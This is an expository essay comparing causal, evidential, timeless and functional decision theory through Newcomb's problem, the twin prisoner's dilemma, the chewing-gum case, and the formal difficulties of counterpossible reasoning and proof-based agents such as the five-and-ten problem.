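# Timeless and causal decision theory: can the right action be read off an algorithm's output?

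## Newcomb's problem and the question in dispute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it wants. In most versions, the agent lists the available acts, works out how probable each outcome is for each act, multiplies each probability by how much it values the outcome, and takes the act with the highest total. The theories differ in how they define these probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses how probable the outcome would be if the agent brought the act about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses how probable the outcome is given that the agent has performed the act. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) as a rival to both. A TDT agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of the computation it runs, wherever that output appears.

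The three theories agree on most everyday choices. They disagree when something in the world matches the agent's choice without being an effect of it, as in Newcomb's problem, the standard example.

### The problem

A predictor studies an agent and then sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The predictor is correct for 90% of the people who one-box and 90% of those who two-box.

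| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor has to be accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Someone who filled every closed box would have a perfect record in a population of one-boxers without predicting anything.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick supposed only that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct. The 90% figure appears in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), and other writers prefer 99% or a predictor who never errs. The choice of figure hardly affects the argument, as the calculations below show.

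Nozick favored taking both boxes, though with some unease. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) gave the causal approach its classic statement and defended the same answer. Causal and evidential theorists went on arguing for decades. Yudkowsky proposed TDT in 2009 and wrote it up at length in 2010, arguing that both camps had overlooked a third kind of rule. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presented functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The entry on TDT at LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes FDT as a successor that keeps TDT's core idea. An argument for FDT therefore often bears on TDT too, though the two theories are not identical.

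### Two ways to compute expected utility

Let u(x) be the value of an outcome x to the agent, and let dollars stand in for value. An EDT agent rates an act a by averaging over outcomes, using the probability of each outcome conditional on the act:

EDT: V(a) = Σₓ u(x) · P(x | a)

In Newcomb's problem, conditional on taking one box, the closed box is full with probability 0.9. Conditional on taking both, it is full with probability 0.1. So:

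- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The EDT agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability q about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the agent expects more money from one box whenever $1,000,000 × q exceeds $1,000,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000, which is true when q is above 0.5005.

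CDT has the same form with a different probability in it:

CDT: U(a) = Σₓ u(x) · P(x | do(a))

The expression do(a) marks the difference between making something the case and finding out that it is. Taking one box does not put money into a box that the predictor closed earlier, so the probability that the closed box is full is the same whichever act the agent considers. Call that probability p. Then:

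- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the value of p. An agent confident that it will two-box sets p at 0.1 and expects $100,000 from one box or $101,000 from both. An agent confident that it will one-box sets p at 0.9 and expects $900,000 or $901,000. The CDT agent can therefore accept that one-boxers average $900,000, and expect $101,000 for itself, while still finding that the extra box adds $1,000 in either case.

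The constant $1,000 advantage of taking both boxes reflects an older principle, dominance. If an agent prefers A to B both when some condition holds and when it fails, and its choice has no causal effect on whether the condition holds, then it should choose A. Here the condition is that the closed box is full. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Yudkowsky does not accept the conclusion that the agent should take both, but he gives the argument its full force by letting the closed box have no back, so that a friend of the agent can see inside but cannot signal. If she cares only about what the agent will take home now, she will hope the agent takes both boxes, whatever she sees.

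The clause about causal effect is essential. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather not have revised. Not revising is then the dominant act, but her argument is bad because revising affects whether she passes. Nozick presented the puzzle as a clash between expected utility and dominance, then suggested limiting dominance to conditions that the act does not causally influence.

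Yudkowsky and Soares object that dominance in this form gives CDT no independent support. The claim that two-boxing is better "either way" assumes that the prediction stays fixed when we imagine a different act, and the two sides disagree about exactly that assumption. If the prediction instead changes with the agent's output, one-boxing is better, and FDT has its own dominance principle. The objection seems logically sound, but it applies to both sides. Dominance gives someone who already doubts the causal way of holding things fixed no new reason to accept it, and FDT's version of the principle is no more neutral, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede. They prefer to compare the theories by how much utility their followers tend to obtain, which is a separate argument with its own problems.

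### Causal graphs and surgery

The do(a) in the causal formula needs a definition, and TDT borrows the same machinery, so the details are worth having. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, supplied the version that Yudkowsky uses. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In Yudkowsky's introductory example, the season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on; rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet; and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

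P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

Someone who sees a wet pavement should become more confident that it has rained, but not if they wet it themselves by emptying a bucket over it. To represent the bucket, Pearl sets the variable "wet" to the chosen value, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and removes its factor, P(wet | rain, sprinkler). The new value affects everything downstream, here the slipperiness, while everything upstream keeps the probability it had before. Writers on the subject call this operation surgery, and P(x | do(a)) is the probability of x after surgery has set the act to a.

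Surgery can reverse a verdict. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them inclined to chew gum, while gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses and 99% of those who abstain. Among non-carriers the rates are 8% and 11%. To have numbers to work with, suppose that half the population carries the gene, and that 90% of carriers chew gum against 10% of everyone else. Conditional on chewing, the chance of death is then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 81%; conditional on abstaining it is about 20%. Read straight off the conditional probabilities, gum looks like poison. Now cut the arrow from the gene to the chewing. The chance of carrying the gene stays at one half whatever the agent does, and the figures become 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining. The CDT agent chews, and most people think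 it is right to. (Defenders of EDT have a reply, the "tickle defence": an agent who notices a craving for gum already has the bad news, so the act of chewing adds none.)

A graph for Newcomb's problem can have the same shape. The agent's state of mind at seven o'clock influences both the prediction, which determines what goes into the closed box, and what the agent does at eight. The act and the contents of the box together determine the payoff. A CDT agent performs surgery on the act at eight o'clock, which cuts the arrow from its earlier state of mind to the act and leaves the probability that the closed box is full unchanged. Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's problem and cases like the gum case have the same structure, and that whoever chews the gum should also take both boxes.

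Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. They argue that a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a gene does not, so a graph that treats the two alike is incomplete. TDT and their formulation of FDT add a node to the graph for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to both the prediction and the act. The agent intervenes on this node, whereas in causal decision theory it intervenes on the act.

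### Acts, procedures and what they return

The phrase "the agent's decision" can refer to several different things, and arguments in this area tend to slide between them.

An act is an event with a time and a place, such as picking up the closed box at eight o'clock. A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The predictor can respond to the disposition at seven because it already exists then. A decision procedure is a method that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. Different procedures can produce the same disposition. An EDT agent one-boxes because of the expected payoff, but an agent that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet will also one-box if the options are labeled so that one-boxing comes first.

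TDT depends on the notion of a procedure's output, which is the action the procedure returns for a given problem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this output to the answer to a sum. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to show it. Both displays reflect the same logical fact about the sum. On this view, the agent's act is similarly one occurrence of the procedure's output, and the predictor's forecast, when accurate, is another.

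The procedure an agent uses to decide, as well as its output, can affect how much money the agent receives. In Nozick's original version, the predictor also leaves the closed box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky drops this condition, so that only the choice counts. He also rejects the idea that an agent can "decide" on one box and then take two. On his account, whatever the agent ends up doing is its decision, and a competent predictor forecasts that.

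At the object level, an agent compares the actions open to it now, here taking one box or two. Comparing decision procedures or dispositions is a separate, meta-level question, and the answers need not match. If an agent could irrevocably bind itself at six o'clock, before the predictor arrives, to take one box, even CDT would favour doing so, because the binding would cause the million to be there. This does not show that an unbound agent at eight should leave the $1,000 behind. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarises the classic two-boxing argument, which relies on this distinction. The predictor has chosen to reward people with a certain disposition, but the closed box is already full or empty when the agent chooses.

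### Two claims

With these terms in hand, the case for one-boxing divides into two claims.

One claim is that a TDT agent that finds itself in Newcomb's problem without warning, with the boxes already on the table, takes only the closed box. It doesn't need to have promised or resolved to do so beforehand, or to rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky shows that an agent can behave this way by describing one named Gloria. For each choice, she calculates the average payoff to the sort of agent who makes it, then makes the choice with the higher average. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the averages are $900,000 for taking only the closed box and $101,000 for taking both. Yudkowsky remarks that Gloria could be a short computer program and that there is nothing mysterious about such a program existing. When he introduces her, he states that he has not yet claimed she is rational.

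The other claim is that taking one box is itself the right act, regardless of the merits of being an agent like Gloria. This is a claim about reasons, so describing Gloria's behaviour does not establish it.

The first claim can be true while the second is false. A machine programmed only to pick up the closed box one-boxes without any earlier commitment, and against a predictor who is right 90% of the time it averages $900,000. Few people would treat its behavior as evidence of what a person facing the two boxes ought to do. Gloria is much more sophisticated than the machine and adapts to other problems, but a causal theorist can grant that and still hold that she gives up $1,000 every time she plays. The reverse is also possible, since one-boxing might be right for some reason that TDT fails to capture.

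Advocates of TDT recognize that showing an agent can one-box without a commitment doesn't yet show that it should. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this question explicitly. LessWrong's entry argues that if rationality is about winning, then one-boxing is rational. That argument depends on whether rationality is about winning, and on what counts as winning. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue more specifically that, although agents may have no say in which decision procedure they implement, it is quite another thing to hold that they have no say in what action they output.

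A causal theorist can accept that two-boxers have a say in what they output, and that they exercise it by taking both boxes. But the causal theorist denies that a say over the output at eight o'clock is also a say over a prediction made at seven. The disagreement therefore comes down to what an agent is comparing when it compares possible outputs of its own procedure. If the output is what the agent settles by deliberating at eight, TDT is an object-level rule with an unusual account of what one chooses, and its verdict competes directly with CDT's. If the output is instead a feature of the agent that the predictor had already read by seven, comparing outputs means comparing kinds of agent. TDT's verdict at eight then amounts to the advice that CDT would itself have given at six, when following it could still have affected the prediction.

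## How timeless decision theory computes an action

### Two calculators

In his 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky uses an example with two calculators to argue that an ordinary causal graph leaves something out. An engineer on Earth sets both calculators to multiply 123 by 456. She inspects every transistor and satisfies herself that both work, but she does not do the multiplication. She then sends one calculator to Mars and the other to Venus. If she later hears that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before any signal could pass between the planets.

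In another post that year, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he compares the calculators to two envelopes that hold copies of one letter. Opening the Mars envelope tells someone what is in the Venus envelope, unless she read the letter before it was copied. In causal-graph terms, reading the letter "screens off" each envelope from the other. The rule is that if neither of two events causes the other, and an observer knows all their common causes and none of their joint effects, her remaining uncertainty about one must be independent of her uncertainty about the other. The engineer knows every physical fact that the two calculators have in common, so by this rule her expectations about the two displays should be independent, but they plainly are not.

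Treating the calculators' displays as independent would also cost her money. In Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript, one calculator is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both compute 678 × 987. A trustworthy source reports that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and someone who knows nothing more gives each number a probability of one half. If the displays were independent, there would be a one in four chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second, so a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. But someone who trusts the calculators expects them to show the same number, and would not pay even ten cents for the ticket.

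To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node to the graph for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node's value is a fact of arithmetic that the engineer has not worked out and that her inspection did not reveal, so the node still links the displays even when she knows everything physical about them. The graph also works when a calculator is faulty. If three calculators do the same multiplication, and two show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086, most people would conclude that the third is wrong. The graph leads to the same conclusion because each display is evidence about their common parent.

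The node represents a gap in a reasoner's knowledge, and someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would never be uncertain about its value. Yudkowsky denies that it commits him to a separate realm of multiplications that move electrons. He also distinguishes algorithms from computations. Multiplication is an algorithm, which returns different results for different inputs, while 678 × 987 is a computation with one result. Likewise, an agent's general way of deciding is an algorithm, and applying it to particular beliefs and a particular problem is a computation with a single output.

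### From sums to choices

Yudkowsky applies the idea to decisions by imagining Andy, whose mind runs on a computer, so others can copy it exactly. At seven o'clock the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy through Newcomb's problem and put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the copy leaves the $1,000 behind. At eight the original Andy chooses, and barring a hardware fault, he does what the copy did. An observer who inspected Andy completely at seven but cannot work out what he will do is in the same position as the engineer. If she learns the copy's choice, she also learns the original's. Her graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's computation, with arrows to both the copy's choice and Andy's.

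Like the observer, Andy doesn't know his output until he finishes deliberating, and Yudkowsky thinks he should use the same graph as the observer. Yudkowsky accuses causal theorists of abandoning that graph when they make their own choice. His example is Bob, a causal theorist who has watched the predictor play a thousand games without a mistake. Bob confidently expects the box to be full when another player takes only that box, but he treats his own act as unconnected to the prediction when he considers doing the same. If the predictor works by exact copying, Bob is imagining a world in which the same computation has returned two different answers.

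This is a good argument about what Bob should believe, but it does not yet establish what he should do. Yudkowsky grants that someone can use the enlarged graph to assign probabilities and still decline to follow TDT. A causal theorist can accept the node for the output, use it to forecast what every player (including himself) will find in the box, and then choose by intervening on the physical act. Yudkowsky considers the criticism that TDT simply postulates one-boxing, since it alters every other instance of the computation along with the agent's own. He answers with the calculator example, which does show that the instances should be linked in a model of the world. TDT and causal decision theory still differ on whether an agent should also treat the instances as changing together when it weighs its options.

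### The procedure

Under TDT, the right action can be read off an algorithm's output. *Ingredients* summarizes the theory in one instruction, which begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and also covers every other instance and simulation of that computation. To follow this instruction, the agent does the following:

1. It draws a causal graph of its situation, with a node for each computation whose result matters and which it has not worked out. One of these nodes is the output of the computation it is now running.
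2. It conditions on whatever it knows about the initial state of that computation, such as its own beliefs and desires.
3. For each available action, it performs surgery on the output node, setting it to that action, and recomputes everything downstream.
4. It works out the expected utility of the action from the probabilities that result.
5. It returns the action with the highest total.

The 2010 manuscript describes this procedure in words and puts off the formal statement, because Yudkowsky wanted to add further steps to it. The formula comes from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*:

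TDT: argmax[A in Actions] Σ[O in Outcomes] Utility(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

"Argmax" selects the action A that makes the rest of the expression largest. The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and Utility(O) is how much the agent values each one. The symbol □→ is a counterfactual arrow, so "X □→ O" means that O would come about if X were true. P gives the probability that O would come about if this computation returned A, calculated by surgery on the output node. The agent takes what follows the vertical bar as given. The computation will return only one action, so supposing that it returns any other is a logical counterfactual. The formula also takes the graph as given, and whether anyone can always construct a suitable one is a separate problem.

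The words "this computation" make the formula refer to itself. This isn't circular, because the agent can name its output without knowing the value in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. The surgery also prevents a regress, because a TDT agent supposes an output and works out what follows from it. An agent that tried to predict its output by running a full model of itself would never finish, since that model would have to run a model of itself, and so on.

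Cutting the arrows into the node also blocks a bad inference. Suppose that action 6 is worth 6 to the agent and action 7 is worth 7. After evaluating action 7, the agent considers action 6 and reasons, "I always choose the best option, and I know of one worth 7. So if I choose action 6, it must be worth at least 7." This reasoning is valid, but it reaches a false conclusion because it treats the choice as evidence about what led to it. When a TDT agent supposes that its output is action 6, it infers nothing about why the computation returned that action, so it still values the action at 6.

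### Newcomb's problem and the copy

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the value a TDT agent gives the output node determines the act and also affects the prediction. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as EDT's, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so the agent takes one box. A CDT agent's surgery doesn't change the prediction, so the closed box is full with the same probability p whichever act the agent chooses, and the expected payoff is $1,000 higher for taking both.

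The predictor need not run an exact copy of Andy's computation. The young Gauss summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, and a predictor can take similar shortcuts with Andy. If the color of the walls doesn't affect his reasoning, she can leave it out of her model. For a predictor who sometimes errs, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction and attaches an error rate to it. The arrow points this way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not the reverse. Yudkowsky admits that the device is somewhat ad hoc, and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for representing how computations relate to one another.

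A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy removes this complication. Yudkowsky and Soares place an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect without communicating. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the predictor's. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, a CDT agent expects $1,000,000p from cooperating and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from defecting. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

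A TDT agent has one output node with an arrow to each prisoner. If she sets it to "cooperate", both cooperate and she expects $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she expects $1,000. She ignores the cells in which the prisoners act differently, because they would require one computation to return two answers. She therefore cooperates, even though she doesn't care at all what happens to her twin. Douglas Hofstadter had earlier argued for cooperation in such one-off dilemmas, calling it "superrationality", and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of this idea.

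If TDT always sided with EDT there would be little reason to want a third theory. The chewing-gum case is where they part.

### The chewing-gum problem

Philosophers call cases of this kind Solomon's problem, after a version in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic rulers tend to do such things and also tend to lose their thrones, but it is their bearing that provokes the revolts. Yudkowsky's gum case, with its gene for both chewing and throat abscesses, has the same structure. The death rates were:

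| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Let g be the probability that the agent carries the gene, given everything she knows about herself before she decides. A TDT agent sets her output node and holds g fixed, because the gene is upstream of that node. Her chance of death is then 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) if she chews and 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) if she abstains. The difference is 0.10g + 0.03(1 − g), so chewing lowers the risk by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on g. A CDT agent gets the same result because her act is also downstream of the gene. An EDT agent who doesn't notice her own cravings lets g vary with her choice, so she avoids the gum.

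Although this problem has no predictor, a TDT agent should still ask whether her output is also that of the gene's carriers, because carriers resemble one another in how they decide. Yudkowsky approaches this question through a puzzle about the statistics. In a population of causal theorists, everyone who had read the research would chew, whether or not they carried the gene, so chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. To preserve the correlation, he supposes that people without the gene are naive evidential reasoners, who avoid gum, and that the gene makes carriers decide by a different method, which leads them to chew.

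His graph for this population has an output node for each method. The gene has an arrow to whether a person chews, because it determines which method that person uses. It has no arrow to either output node, because a gene can't change what a given method returns. When someone who uses the carriers' method considers abstaining, she has to suppose that the method returns "abstain" for everyone who uses it. Every carrier would then abstain, so abstaining would no longer be a sign of not having the gene, and more carriers would die. If she thinks "if only I abstained, I would probably not have the gene", she is imagining a change in her own decision while holding fixed the decisions of others who run the same computation. Yudkowsky argues that the naive evidential reasoner makes the same mistake here as Bob.

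Because of the second step, an agent who notices a craving for gum should already have raised her estimate of g before she considers what to do. This builds the tickle defence into the theory. Yudkowsky objects that a CDT agent chooses the right act but uses the wrong probability, since she relies on the gene's frequency in the general population even though her own taste for gum suggests that she carries it. That is a fair criticism of a careless CDT agent, but a careful one can make the same update before her surgery. TDT, as Yudkowsky formulated it, does not cover agents that cannot observe their own desires.

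The table below compares the three theories. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for the gum case: half the population carries the gene, and 90% of carriers chew gum, compared with 10% of non-carriers. The CDT and TDT agents know nothing else about their own genes.

| | Arrows the agent cuts | Newcomb's problem: one box / both | Exact copy: cooperate / defect | Risk of death: chew / abstain |
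|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | None | $900,000 / $101,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | 81% / 20% |
| CDT | Those into the physical act | $1,000,000p / $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $1,000,000p / $1,000,000p + $1,000 | 48.5% / 55% |
| TDT | Those into the output | $900,000 / $101,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | 48.5% / 55% |

### Determining without changing

TDT's graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction, so an agent who one-boxes for TDT's reasons is not trying to change the past. The agent agrees with the causal theorist that picking up a box at eight o'clock has no effect on what the predictor did at seven. But it denies that this settles which boxes to take, because the act and the prediction both reflect the algorithm's output. Yudkowsky notes that TDT counts as a causal decision theory if the label covers any theory that uses inherently causal language.

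Yudkowsky supports this with an account of choice. An object changes by having different states at different times, as when an egg is whole at seven and broken at eight. The future as a whole can't change like that, because there is no second time dimension in which next Tuesday is first one way and then another. When people say they have changed their future, Yudkowsky thinks, they have only changed their prediction of it. Their deliberation still matters, because what happens on Tuesday depends on what they decide. He therefore proposes saying that choices "determine" outcomes rather than "change" them. Even if physics fixes all of an agent's reasoning, that reasoning is part of the physics that produces the outcome. Choices would fail to determine outcomes only in a world like one he describes, where an alien author's machinery forces events back to a written plot whatever the characters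 decide.

Yudkowsky tests the account on Martin Gardner's 1974 variant, in which the second box is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player wins the million if the number is prime, but cannot check whether it is. The predictor chose a prime only if she expected the player to take that box alone. Gardner observed that nobody can turn a prime number into a composite one by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that nobody can change the output of their own decision computation either, since it is also the fixed result of a fixed computation. If agents cannot control anything fixed, then they do not control their own decisions.

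A causal theorist can reply that this stretches the word "control". Yudkowsky describes control as a relation between two parts of the world, one of which acts on the other, and he supplies a test that the causal theorist can use. Suppose the predictor expects a player to take both boxes, but an outside force she did not foresee presses the button for one box instead. The box is empty, so the player gets nothing. On this test, the button controls which boxes the player takes but not what is in them.

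Each side seems to be partly right. If nobody can control what is already fixed, and the future is as fixed as the past, then nobody controls anything, so one-boxing can't be a mistake just because the boxes' contents are already fixed. But causal theorists don't need to rely on the contents being fixed. They can grant that past and future are equally determinate, and say that a choice at eight causes some things and not others, and that a reasonable chooser attends to what the choice causes. Yudkowsky's account of determination doesn't refute this position. It shows that a choice can be said without contradiction to "determine" a prediction made an hour earlier, but it doesn't show that an agent should choose on that basis.

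Arguing further against the causal position, he points out that EDT, CDT and TDT agents may want exactly the same things and disagree only about how probable each outcome would be given each act. Observation can't settle that disagreement directly, because an agent sees only the results of the act it performs. But he thinks TDT has an advantage. If a TDT agent takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, it gets the result it predicted, whereas a CDT agent that tries taking one box has to revise its predictions first.

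He adds an example in which the predictor has filled the box for 63 of the last 100 players. A third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet, at five for one, that the box is full. A CDT agent who relies on the 63% figure will press it and lose the $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect answer the bet through their causal agent, Carl. He can work out from his own reasoning that he will take both boxes, so he expects the closed one to be empty and would refuse the bet. He would also say that taking only the closed box would have left him with nothing, although nearly everyone who does so finds a million dollars in it. Carl sees no conflict, because those people's boxes, unlike his, were already full when they chose.

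### What functional decision theory keeps

FDT keeps the core of this procedure under new names. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "decision function" where Yudkowsky had spoken of an abstract computation, and they call the relation that the output node represents "subjunctive dependence." When two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since a different display would have led her to write something different. Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, the Tokyo calculator's color does not depend on the Paris calculator's, because buying a green calculator in Paris would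 have left the one in Tokyo pink.

Under this definition, the predictor's accuracy alone does not determine the right choice. If she is right 90% of the time because she models how the agent reasons, her prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function, so a TDT or FDT agent takes one box. If she is equally accurate because she checks for a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers, her prediction does not depend on that output, and the same agent takes both boxes for the same reason it chews the gum.

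Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal and functional rules in matching form:

CDT: argmax[a] E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: argmax[a] E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is its graph. FDT(P, G, x), the output of the FDT procedure given P, G and x, replaces the physical act, ACT. The rules also use the observation x differently, which doesn't matter in the three problems above but does when the agent can already see what is in the boxes.

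The agent asks what would follow if its function returned a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares find no advantage in asking instead what would follow if the agent used a different function, though this might seem simpler and would turn the choice into a comparison between kinds of agent. The predictor modeled the function the agent actually has. To benefit from a different one, the agent would have to imagine her predicting as though its actual function behaved differently, which is the supposition the variant was meant to avoid.

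Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real* (2006) and had explored similar ideas earlier, offered another way of stating TDT in a comment on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent regards itself as an abstract computation and asks what its output brings about. In Drescher's, the agent regards itself as one of several physical bodies that run the computation, and asks what would be true "if-timelessly" it performed a certain act. Drescher took the two versions to be the same theory, but his makes TDT easier to compare with CDT, because both theories then start from a physical act, such as picking up one box, and differ in what else the agent should suppose along with it. He thought that people may have no built-in commitment to supposing things in the timeless way. If so, they need a reason to adopt it, and that reason has to work even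 for someone whom the predictor examined before they were persuaded.

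## Whether the theory always yields a definite output

A TDT agent compares actions by supposing, for each one, that its computation returns it, though the computation will return only one. If it returns "one box", the supposition that it returns "both boxes" is mathematically false, like a wrong answer to a sum. Unless something determines what follows from such a supposition, the procedure doesn't select an action, so there is no output that could be right.

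### Reasoning from a false sum

In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion). If the answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's sum, 6288 + 1048 = 7336, were 7337 while the rest of arithmetic stayed the same, then 7336 would equal 7337. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box would hold a million dollars.

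Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that FDT agents can't rank their actions if they reason from impossible suppositions as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction. They could infer that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the closed box would be empty, but they could equally infer that it would hold a million dollars, or a round square. Every action would then lead to every payoff. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, considers imagining the closest world in which a calculation comes out differently. He thinks this is no better, because the laws of nature rest on mathematics and such a world might not even contain atoms.

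Surgery on a graph avoids the explosion because the agent deletes whatever determined the output node and writes in a new value, so the graph no longer contains the fact that the supposition contradicts. But the agent still has to decide which other facts to keep. Suppose FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz asks whether an agent who imagines FDT returning A in the first problem can still assume that it returns B′ in the second. If not, the agent may choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second.

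A 2023 draft by Martín Soto, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, shows how hard it is to suppose one false thing without having to falsify others. A predictor wants to know what an agent would do if a certain digit of pi were even, when it is actually odd. He can simulate her and tell the simulation that the digit is even, but the simulated agent may calculate the digit and notice that he is wrong. He would then also have to falsify the part of her calculation that reveals the error, and Soto knows of no principled way to identify that part. A coin toss doesn't raise this problem, because she can't calculate how the coin landed.

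FDT's defenders accept that they need an account of these suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of one the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Levinstein and Soares likewise say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that FDT needs a more worked-out theory to succeed.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that needs no graph. It has its own code and a program that completely describes its environment. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it goes through its actions and looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that if its program returns that action, then that outcome results. It performs the first action for which it finds such a proof. If the environment contains a copy of its code, the proofs take account of the copy without anyone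 having to label it.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Against an exact copy, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, since the two players always act alike. It then looks for a proof that an action leads to 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

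The theory's weak point is its use of "if", because in arithmetic "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. An agent that can prove it won't take an action can therefore prove that the action would lead to any outcome at all. Such proofs are called spurious, and they can make an agent choose badly, as in the five-and-ten problem.

A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its programmer has told it to take the $10 unless it can prove the statement S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." S is provable, even though nothing in the set-up makes the $10 worthless. To see why, suppose S has a proof. The program would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second half, because its condition, taking the $10, isn't met. So if S is provable, S is true, and arithmetic is strong enough to prove this about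 the program. The logician Martin Löb showed that whenever arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. A proof of S therefore exists, and a program with unlimited time to search will find it and take the $5, the worse option, without having proved anything false.

Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids this problem because it looks for the best outcomes first. A spurious proof that an action leads to disaster sustains itself, since the agent then avoids the action. But a spurious proof that an action leads to the best outcome would make the agent take that action, so the agent could not have proved that it wouldn't. Drawing on work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Fallenstein conclude that either the agent gets the best outcome or there is no action it can prove it won't take, so spurious proofs do it no harm.

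That protection disappears when the same method evaluates another program. Suppose the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program being evaluated always returns Low. If the method considers Med before High, it finds a proof that the program never returns Med, infers that Med would lead to 3, and identifies Med as the best option. In a longer paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and so what it would mean to ask what happens if a program that always returns Low "chose" High.

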